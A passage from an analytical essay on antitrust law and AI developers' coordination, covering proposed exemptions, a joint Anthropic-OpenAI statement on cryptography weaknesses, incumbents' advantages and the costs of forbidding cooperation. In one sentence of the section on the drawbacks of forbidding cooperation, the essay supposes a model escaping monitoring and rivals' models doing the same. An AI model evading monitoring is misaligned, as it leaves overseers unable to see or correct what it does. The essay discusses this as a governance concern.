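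Companies that rely on this exemption could still face years in court over their motives, and a developer that saves money by postponing a training run might struggle to prove that security was its only real purpose. The exemption probably wouldn't cover an agreement to make chatbots less flattering, since sycophancy isn't among the listed risks. The bill would also keep the notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers might not learn that their suppliers had agreed to a delay.

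Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration has been hostile to the request. Senators had earlier, at one point, secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

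Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could ease companies' concerns about a challenge from the department, but it wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit like the subscribers'.

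### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not announce a pause in research, although The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked for one.

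Most of this resembles sharing information on incidents, which carries fairly low legal risk. If the companies had agreed on the new safeguards, those would come closer to a joint release condition, but each company may have decided alone. Few customers could sue over a chatbot's refusal to help them break widely used encryption.

The statement is good evidence that close rivals can act together on a dangerous discovery without an antitrust exemption. But this case was unusually easy. Both companies had found weaknesses, so neither gave up a lead by keeping its methods secret, and both depend on that cryptography. They would give up much more by pausing training.

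### Shelter for incumbents and the cost of silence

The main worry about an exemption is that it would protect the companies asking for it. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. Speaking personally, Ferguson said they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

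A pause by the leading companies would give newcomers time to catch up and would not by itself keep them out. The leaders would mainly gain protection from each other, because they could all spend less on training while subscribers kept paying the same price. Newcomers would suffer if the leaders also persuaded governments to require tests that small companies couldn't afford. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by exempting small companies, as California and New York do with their strictest duties.

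Forbidding cooperation also has drawbacks. A developer whose model has found a way to escape monitoring may not warn its rivals if its lawyers advise against it, and another company's model may then escape in the same way. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues in a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026) that legal protection would remove companies' excuse for staying silent. It is hard to tell how often lawyers prevent such warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's members already share information, and the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

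Warnings and common tests do little to restrict competition, so there is a strong case for clear guidance that protects them. A joint delay needs more caution. The carmakers' agreements did harm while regulators and customers didn't know about them, so an exemption for delays would be safer if the agreements were public, ended on a fixed date and left members free to be more careful than the rest. The Senate bill, by contrast, would keep notices secret.

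Companies can avoid much of the antitrust risk by asking for a law. They may lobby for one together, and a company that stops training AI models because a statute requires it isn't conspiring. American states can also approve industry standards that limit competition, but only if officials actively supervise them. In 2015, the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, after it told cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to stop. A state that let AI developers write and enforce their own release rules could face the same objection.

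Companies can also make conditional promises on their own, as Anthropic did with its competitor-contingent commitments. Such a promise isn't an agreement, and courts require more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement. But a promise to be careful if rivals are careful too works best when they respond, and the subscribers claim in their lawsuit that this kind of public exchange is a contract.
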